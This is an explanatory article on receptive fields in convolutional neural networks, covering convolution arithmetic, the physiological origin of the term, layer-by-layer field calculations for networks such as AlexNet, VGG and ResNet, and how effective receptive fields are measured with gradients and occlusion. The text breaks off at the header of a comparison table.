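# Receptive fields in convolutional networks and the difficulty of interpreting deeper units

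## Convolutional layers, pooling and units

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer applies small arrays of numbers, called weights, at every position of the layer below. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the network's errors on example images. In a network that sorts photographs, the last layer gives a score to each category, such as "beagle" or "school bus". The layers in between produce many intermediate values, and no one chooses what these values represent.

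Each intermediate value in a convolutional network depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. This region is a few pixels wide in the first layer and can cover the whole image in the last ones. To learn what a network has learned, researchers usually look for the content in that region that raises a given value. In the first layer, the weights show this fairly well because they multiply pixel colours directly. Deeper weights multiply the outputs of other layers, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, most often the image patches that produce the highest values. These patches can look very convincing, for example when they all show dog faces, and are easy to overinterpret.

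### One convolution by hand

Take a grey image six pixels wide and six high, with 0 for black and 1 for white. It shows a white vertical bar on a black ground, so all six rows are the same. Next to it is a kernel, the array of weights that a layer applies to its input:

```
image            kernel
0 0 1 1 0 0      -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 0 0      -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 0 0      -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0
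0 0 1 1 0 0
```

Starting at the top left corner of the image, the convolution multiplies each of the kernel's nine weights by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Each row of pixels there is 0, 0, 1, which gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows give 3. Two pixels to the right, each row is 1, 1, 0 and gives −1, for a total of −3. The kernel fits at four positions across and four down, so the full result is a 4 × 4 grid in which every row is 3, 3, −3, −3. From left to right, the values are positive where the image changes from dark to bright and negative where it changes from bright to dark. They would be zero over an evenly lit area.

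A *unit* is one kernel applied in this way at every position. The grid it produces is its *feature map*, and "the unit at a position" means a single value in that grid. The literature also calls a unit a "neuron", "filter" or "channel", though some papers reserve "neuron" for the single value. Layers usually also add a constant, the bias, to each value, but here it is zero. Strictly speaking, the operation is a cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the kernel first. The difference does not matter when the weights are learned, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*.

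The feature map then passes through a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Each row becomes 3, 3, 0, 0. The map no longer shows the right-hand edge of the bar, because −3 and 0 both become 0. A second unit with the signs of its kernel reversed would detect that edge, giving rows of 0, 0, 3, 3. If a unit in the next layer adds the two maps, it gets 3, 3, 3, 3, a high value at either kind of edge. Without the ReLU, the sum would be zero everywhere, since each 3 would be added to a −3.

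In *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) traced a square and its reversed-contrast copy through two first-layer units of AlexNet, a widely studied network, and then through a second-layer unit. The two first-layer units preferred opposite contrasts. After the ReLU removed their negative outputs, the second-layer unit produced nearly the same feature map for both squares.

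Pooling shrinks a feature map by summarising small windows of it. Max pooling with a 2 × 2 window divides the 4 × 4 map into four squares and keeps the largest value in each, which leaves two rows of 3, 0. Average pooling takes the mean instead. Dumoulin and Visin describe the benefit of pooling as invariance to small shifts of the input, which holds about half the time for the toy image. If the bar moves one pixel to the left, each row of the map after the ReLU becomes 3, 0, 0, 0, which still pools to 3, 0. If it moves one pixel to the right, each row becomes 0, 3, 3, 0, which pools to 3, 3. The result depends on whether the shift moves a high value into another window.

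The pooling window moved two positions at a time, so its *stride* was 2. A convolution can also have a stride. With a stride of 2, the edge kernel is applied only at the first and third positions of each row and gives 3 and −3, the same result as computing the full row and discarding every second value. The kernel then never covers the sixth column of the image.

Even with a stride of 1, convolution trims the edges of its input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a 240 × 240 image that ten layers of 5 × 5 kernels reduce to 200 × 200, a loss of about 30% of its area. The usual remedy is padding, a border of zeros around the input. For an input of width i, a kernel of width k, a stride of s and p zeros on each side, the output width is

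o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the toy image with a stride of 1 and no padding, this gives 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. One zero on each side would keep the width at 6.

### Channels

A colour image consists of three grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A 3 × 3 kernel therefore has a separate 3 × 3 slice of weights for each channel, 27 weights in all. The unit applies each slice to the matching channel and adds all the products into one number per position, so the three channels produce a single feature map.

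A layer contains many units, each of which has its own kernel and produces one feature map. These maps are the input channels of the next layer, so each kernel there needs a slice of weights for every unit in the layer below. Dumoulin and Visin illustrate a small case with two input maps, three output maps and 3 × 3 kernels, which takes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights. Above a layer of 64 units, a single 3 × 3 kernel has 576 weights. Because these weights correspond to units rather than colours, they cannot be displayed as a small picture. Pooling handles each feature map separately and does not change the number of channels.

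Research in this field often uses the same four networks, all trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories.

- AlexNet is the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained on 1.3 million photographs; it has five convolutional layers, some with max pooling after them, and 60 million parameters.
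- VGG-16, which the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford built in 2014, has sixteen layers of weights and uses small kernels throughout its convolutional layers.
- ResNet is a family of networks of 18 to 152 layers, published by Kaiming He and colleagues in 2015, in which shortcut connections add the input of a group of layers back onto its output.
- InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, runs kernels of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting feature maps.

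AlexNet and VGG-16 end in fully connected layers, where each unit has a weight for every value in the layer below and no longer has a spatial position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also distinguishes AlexNet and VGG, which have one path from the image to any later layer, from ResNet and Inception, which have several.

### Where the term comes from

The term "receptive field" comes from physiology. Fu traces it to Charles Sherrington, who used it in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin where a stimulus could trigger the scratch reflex in the hind leg.

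Keffer Hartline applied the idea to vision in the 1930s. Optic nerve fibres spread in a thin layer over the surface of a frog's retina, and Hartline (1967), in *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, recalls splitting small bundles of them until only one active fibre remained. Some of these fibres fired when a small spot of light moved within a particular area of about a square millimetre. The areas overlapped so much that one point on the retina could belong to the fields of many fibres that responded differently to light, some firing while it was on and others only when it dimmed. Similarly, one position in a convolutional layer has a value for each of many units. Fu notes that Hartline also had trouble saying where a field ended, because the boundary moved with the brightness of the light and with how far the eye had adapted to it.

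David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then studied cells further up the visual pathway, in the cat's cortex. *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defines a cell's receptive field as the region of retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. Hubel and Wiesel sorted 303 cells into two groups. The 233 *simple* cells had separate, side-by-side excitatory and inhibitory areas, and a map of those areas, made with small spots of light, was usually enough to predict how the cell would respond to other shapes. For 117 of these cells the evidence came mainly from moving stimuli, and they acknowledge that some might have turned out less simple on closer study. The 70 *complex* cells could not be mapped this way. One did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a horizontal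 slit of light almost anywhere in its field.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions. An edge anywhere in the region would then excite at least one of the simple cells, which would in turn excite the complex cell. They had no direct evidence of this wiring and called the scheme tentative.

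Kunihiko Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) describes a computer simulation of a network with alternating layers of "S-cells", which are modelled on simple cells and detect local features, and "C-cells", which are modelled on complex cells. All the S-cells in one group have the same input weights at shifted positions, which makes the group a unit in the sense used above. A C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood does, which is close to max pooling. Receptive fields grow with depth until each cell in the last layer covers the entire input. The Neocognitron learned without labels. Yann LeCun and colleagues kept the shared weights but trained them on labelled examples by backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. According to Fu, they introduced the word "convolutional" with their 1989 network for reading handwritten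 zip codes.

### What "this unit encodes X" can mean

Fukushima could easily tell what a C-cell in the last layer represented, because after training, each pattern in the training set activated exactly one of these cells, and that cell responded to none of the other patterns. Units in a network for photographs are harder to interpret. Nobody can show the network every possible image, and a unit may respond weakly to a large share of the images it is shown.

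Hubel and Wiesel ran into a version of this problem with their complex cells. Since spot maps failed, they had to try shapes one after another and describe each cell by whatever influenced its firing most. They warned that this risks over- or underestimating how complex the best stimulus really is. There is a further problem, which is that even a perfect description of the best stimulus would leave a good deal open. When someone writes that a unit encodes X, the sentence can contain any of three claims:

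1. The unit responds most strongly to X.
2. Its responses across all images track X: high when X is in the receptive field, low when it isn't.
3. The network uses the unit's output as a sign of X, so that its later computations about X depend on that output.

An early physiological procedure, described in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, goes beyond the first claim. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues first looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity in a nerve fibre. They then looked for the aspect of that stimulus that caused the activity, such that varying everything else made little difference. This second step bears on the second claim, though it still starts from the stimulus that most excites the fibre and tests variations on it. Neither step tests the third claim, which concerns what happens to the signal later in the network. A unit could track X accurately while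 every weight that the next layer applies to it is close to zero.

One claim about a unit can be true while others are false, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher runs 50,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a clock, through a network. One unit's nine highest responses, all above 11, come from nine white clock faces with black numerals. The first claim, that the unit responds most strongly to clocks, therefore holds, at least for these photographs. The second claim, that the unit detects clocks, fails. Eighty of the other clocks, which are digital or seen from the side, draw a response below 1, and only 20 of the 2,000 photographs that draw a response above 4 show a clock. The rest show wheels, plates, coat buttons and other round things with marks near the rim. Suppose also that, in the next layer, only units that raise the score for "bicycle" give this unit a large weight.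 Setting its output to zero leaves clock recognition unchanged but makes the network miss some bicycles, so the third claim, that the network uses the unit to recognise clocks, fails too.

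## Calculating the receptive field from the architecture

A network's kernel sizes and strides determine which pixels a unit at a given position could depend on. This region is the *theoretical receptive field*, and calculating it requires no training or images. Kernels and images are usually square, so calculating the width is enough.

### The rule

In the toy network above, 2 × 2 max pooling followed a 3 × 3 edge kernel. Each value in the edge map depends on three columns of pixels, and the regions behind neighbouring values start one pixel apart. A pooling window is two values wide, so it depends on 3 + 1 = 4 columns. Because the window moves two positions at a time, the regions behind neighbouring pooled values start two pixels apart. Another 3 × 3 kernel on top would be three pooled values wide. It would need 4 columns for the first value and 2 more for each of the others, or 8 in all,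 but the image has only six.

The same reasoning works for any layer l. Let r be the width of the receptive field, j the distance in input pixels between the regions of neighbouring values, k the kernel size and s the stride. Then

```
r_l = r_(l-1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l-1)
j_l = j_(l-1) · s_l
```

Both r and j start at 1, since a pixel depends only on itself. A ReLU has a kernel size of 1, so it does not enlarge the receptive field. Padding does not appear in the rule because it does not change how far a kernel reaches.

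Substituting each layer into the next gives a single formula for a network of L layers, which *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* derives by working backwards from the output:

r_L = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · (s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)), summed over l = 1 to L.

A layer's stride does not appear in its own term, only in the terms of later layers. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, calculate the receptive field for the same pose-estimation network in both directions and get 400 pixels each time. Working forwards gives the field of every layer in one pass, while working backwards takes a separate pass for each layer of interest. Le and Borji call the result the "effective" receptive field, but most other researchers use that name for the smaller region whose pixels have a noticeable influence.

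### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet's first kernel is 11 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time. Its three pooling layers use 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 2, so neighbouring windows overlap.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Pixels added | Receptive field (r) | Spacing (j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 51 | 8 |
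| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 131 | 16 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 163 | 16 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 195 | 32 |

*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) and *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) list the same sizes for the layers they cover. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) gives smaller sizes, ending at 167, which are exactly what the rule gives for 2 × 2 pooling windows. Shrinking the three pooling windows from 3 × 3 to 2 × 2 removes 4, 8 and 16 pixels, which accounts for the whole difference of 28.

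The first fully connected layer after pool5 receives a 6 × 6 grid of values. Treated as a 6 × 6 kernel, it has a receptive field of 195 + 5 × 32 = 355 pixels, much larger than the 227-pixel input that Long and colleagues used.

Pooling widens the receptive field because its window adds a little and its stride multiplies what every later layer adds. Six consecutive 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of 1 have a field of 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 pixels. With 2 × 2 pooling at a stride of 2 after the second and fourth, the field grows in the sequence 3, 5, (pool) 6, 10, 14, (pool) 16, 24, 32. The pooling windows add 3 of the 19 extra pixels, and the pooling strides account for the other 16. VGG-16 begins with this sequence of layers, and Yu and colleagues calculate that its field reaches 212 pixels at the last pooling layer.

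A convolution with a stride above 1 has the same multiplying effect. *Shallow may be better* (2026) describes a network for measuring fluid flow from pairs of images. The network has twelve 3 × 3 convolutions, and every other one has a stride of 2. Its receptive field is 379 pixels wide, compared with 25 if every stride were 1.

### Dilation, parallel paths and skip connections

Striding reduces resolution because each feature map has fewer positions than the last. Dilation enlarges the receptive field without this loss. A dilated kernel has the same number of weights but skips positions between them, so with a dilation of α it spans α(k − 1) + 1 positions, and this span replaces k in the rule. Three 3 × 3 convolutions with dilations of 1, 2 and 4 have a receptive field 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels wide, compared with 7 for ordinary kernels.

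Dilation also enlarges the receptive field for signals in time. *Real-Time SiPM Pulse Deconvolution for a High-granularity Dual-readout Calorimeter with Neutral Networks* (2026) starts from a small network that finds light pulses in a particle detector. Its receptive field was 7 samples, while a full pulse lasts about 20. Using layers with doubling dilation extended the field to cover the whole pulse. The undilated network still worked fairly well, probably because the peak of a pulse is enough to locate it, so a receptive field smaller than the object is not always a handicap.

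If a network has several paths from the image to a layer, the rule applies to each path separately. The path with the largest receptive field sets the size for the layer, provided that all paths have the same total stride and are centred on the same pixels. Otherwise the size can differ between positions. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a small example in which one output depends on six input values and its neighbour on five.

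A skip connection in a ResNet copies values without widening the receptive field, so the path through all the convolutions determines the field's size. A late unit also receives some signals through shorter paths that include very few kernels. InceptionV1 applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 kernels in parallel and stacks their outputs, so two units in the same layer can have receptive fields of different sizes.

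### Where the region lies

To find the pixels behind a particular value, one also needs the padding. Number the positions and the pixels from 0 and write S for the product of all strides. Write P for the total padding in input pixels, which means each layer's padding multiplied by the strides of the layers before it. For the value at position u, the region runs

from −P + u · S to −P + u · S + r − 1.

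A negative result means that the region starts in the padding. At the last pooling layer of VGG-16, r is 212, S is 32 and P is 90. For an image 224 pixels wide, the layer has seven positions in each row. The region for position 0 runs from −90 to 121, so 90 of its 212 columns are padding. Only the region for position 3, which covers pixels 6 to 217, fits inside the image. In the full grid of 49 positions, only the central one has a region with no padding, and about two thirds of the region for a corner position is padding.

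*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) makes the same observation about AlexNet, where a central pool5 unit covers nearly the whole image and one near the edge has a smaller, clipped receptive field. This is easy to forget when a paper gives a single receptive field size for a layer.

The formula gives the outer edges of the region, but there can be gaps inside it. If a stride is larger than the kernel, or if several layers have the same dilation, some pixels between the edges have no path to the unit.

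### Fields larger than the image

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists the receptive field of the final convolutional features as 195 pixels wide for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so ResNet-152's receptive field is nearly seven times as wide as the image. These figures are for one software library's versions of the networks, and they will differ somewhat in implementations that place strides earlier or later in each block.

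A receptive field as wide as the image covers the whole image only if it is centred on it. A unit at a corner needs a field about twice that width to cover the whole image. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on reconstructing medical scans, treats a field above 640 pixels as the point where all pixels of a 640-pixel image can interact. By the formula above, an output at the centre can depend on every pixel at that size, but an output in the corner still cannot.

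ResNet-50 exceeds even the stricter threshold. Its total padding is 239, so the region for position 0 runs from −239 to 243 and the region for position 6 from −47 to 435. Both contain the entire image, as do all the regions in between. Cropping an image to the field of such a unit therefore gives the whole image plus a border of padding. The fields of the 49 positions in a feature map differ only in where the image sits within that border.

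The border carries some information about position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* tested how far from the edge a network can still determine where something is.

*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) added wider and wider borders around an image until networks could no longer classify the image's location. Networks with large receptive fields could still do this far from the edge, but BagNet-33, a ResNet variant with a receptive field of only 33 pixels, could not. The calculation predicts this failure, because a unit whose receptive field contains no padding has no reference point for its position.

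Receptive fields larger than the input are also common outside photo classification. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) apply the two-line rule to a network that many game-playing agents use. They find a receptive field 141 pixels wide, while the standard input is 64 pixels wide.

### Layers added beyond that point

Once every value in a layer can depend on the whole image, further convolutions bring in no new pixels. They could still combine the existing values in useful ways, so whether they help has to be tested.

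In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter, Schöning and Krumnack (2021) trained four VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. For each layer, they then trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the category from that layer's output alone. If a layer contributes to the classification, its probe should be more accurate than the previous layer's.

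They predicted that progress would stop at the "border layer", the first layer whose inputs already have fields larger than the image. In VGG-16 this is the eighth convolution, since the field is 32 pixels at the sixth and 44 after the pooling layer that feeds the eighth. In all four networks, probe accuracy rose up to the border layer and then levelled off. When they made the field grow faster, by dilating the kernels of VGG-19 or by using a ResNet-18 without its skip connections, the border layer moved to the fifth convolution and the plateau moved with it. This shift is the best evidence that the size of the field matters here, and not just the number of layers.

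Replacing the layers after the border with a simple classifier raised the average accuracy over ten training runs for all eight architectures tested. In another test, removing the first two downsampling steps of ResNet-34 made the receptive field grow four times more slowly and raised accuracy from 82.76% to 92.21%. This second result is harder to interpret because the change also gives every later feature map sixteen times as many positions, which preserves finer detail.

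Richter and colleagues built networks with a path of small kernels beside a path of large ones, and found that the smallest receptive field predicted the plateau. Nothing noticeable happened when only the larger field exceeded the image size. Skip connections likewise let ResNets use layers well past the border calculated from the longest path. The longest path determines which pixels a unit can depend on, but it is evidently a poor guide to when a network has finished combining them.

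An earlier paper from the same group, *Size Matters* (Richter, Byttner and colleagues, 2021), suggests that object size matters more than image size. The researchers placed the 32-pixel photographs at random positions on a black canvas 160 pixels wide, and ResNet-18 developed much the same idle layers as on the bare photographs. When they enlarged the photographs to fill the canvas, more layers contributed. Enlargement alone, which adds no detail, raised the network's accuracy from 84.64% at 32 pixels to 92.79% at 224. At 1,024 pixels accuracy fell to 86.77%, and this time the early layers contributed little.

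Richter and Pal (2022), in *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*, tested the idea on ImageNet. They altered well-known networks so that the smallest-path receptive field of every layer fitted inside the input, mostly by removing a downsampling step, and accuracy improved each time. It rose from 77.1% to 78.5% for EfficientNet-B0, and from 76.1% to 76.3% for VGG-19 under the same training setup.

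These gains are only limited support for the theory. The altered EfficientNet-B0 needs about four times as much computation per image, and the altered VGG-19 more than twice as much. EfficientNet-B3, B4 and B5 also improved, although their receptive fields already fitted the image and the theory predicts no idle layers in them. Richter and Pal point out that the gains in these three networks were smaller, which is consistent with their theory, but finer feature maps and extra computation probably explain a good part of the improvement in all the networks.

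Added layers can also stop helping for other reasons. In *The Effective Depth Paradox*, Fischer and Pitts (2026) trained VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 pixels. The VGG networks soon stopped gaining from added layers, while the others continued to improve. Oversized fields cannot be the cause, because even in VGG-19 the units that feed the last convolution have fields of 220 pixels, smaller than the image. Fischer and Pitts attribute the difference to training, because shortcuts and parallel branches shorten the paths along which error signals travel back. They acknowledge that, with only eight networks, their correlations cannot separate this explanation from the effect of layer count alone.

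Among the game-playing networks, however, a deeper version with a receptive field of 301 pixels did better than the original, even though the original's field already exceeded the input. Trumpp and colleagues could not isolate the reason, because the deeper version also had far fewer weights in its final layers.

### Operations that take in the whole image at once

Some operations make the layer-by-layer calculation irrelevant. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, so everything after it depends on the whole image. Many networks do this just before the final classification, so it has little effect on the study of earlier units.

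Squeeze-and-excitation modules can extend the receptive field to the whole image early in a network. Each module averages every feature map over all positions, calculates one multiplier per map from these averages, and multiplies all values in the map by it. A value near the top left corner can then change because of a pixel at the bottom right. Spatial attention similarly calculates a multiplier for each position, usually using a global summary. EfficientNet contains squeeze-and-excitation modules from its first blocks onwards, so the receptive field of 3,079 pixels that Richter and Pal give for EfficientNet-B7 is calculated from the convolutions alone.

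In practice, the local calculation can remain informative. When Richter and colleagues added squeeze-and-excitation, spatial attention or both to ResNet-18, the plateau in probe accuracy did not move. The modules give each unit access to the whole image, but only through a few averages, which carry much less detail than a kernel applied directly to a region.

### What the calculation guarantees

In a network without such global operations, pixels outside a unit's theoretical receptive field cannot affect it, whatever the image or the weights. *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (2025) relies on this when processing biological images too large to handle in one piece. The method splits an image into overlapping tiles and discards the outer part of each tile's output. The size of the receptive field determines how much overlap is needed to rule out edge effects as the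 source of any visible seams.

A unit's receptive field limits the size of the pattern it can respond to. A pool1 unit in AlexNet has a receptive field 19 pixels wide, so it cannot respond to a dog's face 100 pixels wide as a whole, even if the images that activate it most strongly all contain such a face. It could at most respond to a small part of the face, such as the edge of an eye.

The calculation shows only that a pixel inside the field may have a path to the unit, not how much that pixel affects the unit's output. The weights along a path can be close to zero, and pixels near the centre usually have many more paths than those near the edge.

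## Which pixels in the receptive field matter

A unit after five 3 × 3 convolutions in a row has a theoretical receptive field 11 pixels wide. A single path through the layers connects a corner pixel of that field to the unit, while 2,601 paths connect the central pixel. The signals from these paths add up, so a small change to the central pixel usually affects the unit much more than the same change to a corner pixel.

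Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced the term *effective receptive field* for the part of the receptive field whose pixels have a non-negligible effect on the unit's output. They showed that this part is often small and that its share of the theoretical field shrinks as a network gets deeper. Their proof applies to simplified networks, so its conclusions need to be checked against measurements on trained networks.

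### Counting paths

Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel, which is the ratio of the change in output to a very small change in the pixel. Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all pixels in one pass. They set the gradient to 1 at the unit's position in its feature map and 0 everywhere else, then propagate it back to the image.

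The derivative is a sum over all paths from the pixel to the unit, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. In the simplest case, every layer has one unit, a stride of 1, no ReLU and weights that all equal 1. Every product is then 1, so the derivative is just the number of paths. Rows and columns behave independently here, which means that one dimension is enough. For kernels of width 3, the counts are:

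```
1 layer                   1   1   1
2 layers              1   2   3   2   1
3 layers          1   3   6   7   6   3   1
4 layers      1   4  10  16  19  16  10   4   1
5 layers  1   5  15  30  45  51  45  30  15   5   1
```

Each number is the sum of the three nearest numbers in the row above. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 51 × 51 = 2,601 paths after five layers. Kernels of width 2 would give Pascal's triangle. For any kernel width above 1, the rows approach a Gaussian curve as the number of layers grows.

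To find the width of the curve, think of a path as a random walk from the unit down to the image. At each layer, the path moves to one of k positions with equal probability, and the variance of one such step is (k² − 1)/12. The variances of n independent steps add up, so the standard deviation of the end point is

σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

For 3 × 3 kernels this simplifies to √(2n/3). About 95% of a Gaussian lies within two standard deviations of the centre, which gives the following widths:

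| 3 × 3 layers | Theoretical width | σ | Width within 2σ of the centre | Share of theoretical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 7 | 66% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 15 | 36% |
| 80 | 161 | 7.3 | 29 | 18% |

The first row agrees with the path counts, since the middle seven columns hold 231 of the 243 paths, or 95%. Quadrupling the number of layers makes the theoretical field about four times as wide but the effective field only twice as wide. In the 80-layer network, the effective field covers about 3% of the theoretical field's area.

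Enlarging the kernels widens the effective field much faster than adding layers, because σ is nearly proportional to the kernel width k. Eight layers of 21 × 21 kernels and eighty layers of 3 × 3 kernels both have a theoretical width of 161 pixels, but the region within two standard deviations of the center is 69 pixels wide with the larger kernels and 29 with the smaller ones.

### From equal weights to real ones

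Before training, a network's weights are random numbers with a mean of zero. The average derivative is then zero at every pixel, because positive and negative values cancel out across networks. Luo and colleagues therefore calculate the variance of the derivative, which spreads from layer to layer as the path counts do. The typical size of the derivative is the square root of this variance, so its bell curve is wider by a factor of √2. The widths in the table are therefore somewhat low for random weights, but the growth with √n is the same.

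This argument assumes that the weights are independent of each other and of the gradients arriving from the layers above. That is reasonable at the start of training, but training adjusts the weights together. The argument also simplifies ReLUs, which let the gradient through where their input is positive and block it elsewhere. Luo and colleagues treat each ReLU as a gate that is open at random, regardless of the weights, which weakens the gradient by the same factor everywhere and doesn't change its shape. In a real network, the image determines which gates are open, so the map of derivatives changes from one image to the next.

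The proof for fixed weights also requires them to be positive, and Luo and colleagues leave negative weights to future work. Negative weights can make a large difference. For example, suppose one row of the edge kernel from the toy network, −1, 0, 1, is followed by a layer that adds up three neighbouring values. Without a ReLU in between, the derivatives for the five columns of pixels are −1, −1, 0, 1, 1. The central column has no influence, even though it has the most paths, because the contributions of those paths cancel.

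Fu shows a trained unit with an uneven field of this kind in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. Bright spots on the left of its receptive field raise its output, and bright spots in the middle lower it. But most of Fu's maps for AlexNet's third to fifth layers look like centred Gaussian blobs.

### Strides, dilation and skip connections

The *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* (2016) points out that a convolution after a stride is equivalent to a dilated convolution at full resolution, so the same theory covers both. Each step of the random walk becomes longer by the spacing j from the receptive field rule, and the variances still add up:

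σ² = Σ j_(l−1)² · (k_l² − 1)/12, summed over the layers l.

Suppose a network has three stages of four 3 × 3 convolutions each. If the spacing is 1 throughout, σ after each stage is 1.6, 2.3 and 2.8 pixels, matching the √n growth described earlier. If the spacing doubles from one stage to the next, σ is 1.6, 3.7 and 7.5 pixels. Each stage then contributes four times as much variance as the one before it, so the latest stage contributes most of the total and σ roughly doubles each time.

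This explains a measurement that at first seems to contradict √n growth. Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, calculated σ for the central position at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages, averaged over 5,000 photographs from the COCO object detection dataset. From one stage to the next, σ grew by a factor of 2.29 on average, close to the doubling of the spacing. The √n rule holds while the spacing stays constant, and the strides account for most of the growth beyond that. The formula also gives ratios slightly above 2 for the early stages, with 2.24 and then 2.05 in the three-stage example. Lee and colleagues report only the average of three ratios for one network, and the individual ratios probably differ because ResNet-50's stages do not all have the same number of layers.

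With strides, a few late layers account for most of the variance, and these are too few to produce a smooth bell curve. Luo and colleagues therefore expect a clear Gaussian only in networks with many more layers. In one test, they replaced three layers of a 15-layer network with dilated ones. The effective field grew considerably but was rectangular.

Skip connections make the effective field smaller. A ResNet with 16 blocks of two convolutions has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes from input to output, because a signal can pass through or skip each block. Only one route includes all 32 convolutions. The most common length is 16 convolutions, shared by 12,870 routes, and the field for a route of that length is 1/√2, or 71%, as wide as the field for the longest route. The overall field is a weighted sum of Gaussians of different widths, and Luo and colleagues have no exact formula for it. The result is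 consistent with the probe experiments of Richter and colleagues, in which the longest route poorly predicted where a ResNet stops combining pixels.

### Measuring with gradients

Luo and colleagues first tested the theory on untrained networks of different depths, averaging over 20 runs. On a logarithmic scale, the width of the effective field rose with the number of layers at a slope of 0.56 (0.5 was predicted), and its share of the theoretical width fell at a slope of −0.43 (−0.5 was predicted). The maps were almost perfect Gaussians in networks without ReLUs and rougher in networks with them, partly because a unit whose output is zero has no gradient.

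They then trained two ResNets. The first classifies the 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 photographs and has 17 residual blocks without downsampling, which give it a theoretical field of 74 pixels. Its effective field grew during training but still did not fill the image. The second network labels every part of a street scene and has a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to about 150 during training.

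Training thus widened the field by half, which the random-weight theory does not predict. Even so, 150 pixels is only 30% of the theoretical width. Luo and colleagues suspect that the usual random starting weights are poor because they make the initial field too small. They tried starting with smaller weights at the centre of each kernel and larger ones around it. This sped up training by 30% in a few runs on CIFAR-10, but the benefit was not consistent.

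In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the task can limit the effective field. They trained small convolutional networks to predict how crystal grains in a metal grow, as a fast substitute for a physical simulation. One network had a theoretical field 35 pixels wide, but its effective field averaged 12.3 pixels in diameter and covered 9.7% of the theoretical area.

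They also trained networks of increasing depth to predict 10, 100 or 1,000 simulation steps ahead. The effective field grew with depth and then levelled off. It reached a larger size when the networks predicted further ahead, since changes in the metal then have time to spread further. The prediction error fell steeply until the field stopped growing, and slowly afterwards.

Depth alone therefore does not determine the effective field of a trained network. Grains grow according to local physical laws, which limits how much of the surroundings is useful. Recognising objects in photographs has no such obvious limit, so the effective field may not level off in networks trained for that task.

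### Measuring with occluders

Another approach is to cover part of an image and see how much the unit's output changes. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* applied this method to two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One was trained to classify ImageNet photographs by object, and the other to classify photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene.

For each unit, the researchers took the images that produced the highest responses from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image and covered a different spot in each copy with an 11 × 11 patch of random pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time. They then mapped how much the unit's output changed when each spot was covered. They shifted each image's map to centre it on the position of the unit's highest response, then averaged the maps.

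The table compares their results with the theoretical sizes. The path-counting column comes from applying the variance formula above to AlexNet's layers, treating pooling as an average and taking four standard deviations as the width.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Path counting | Occlusion, Places network | Occlusion, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
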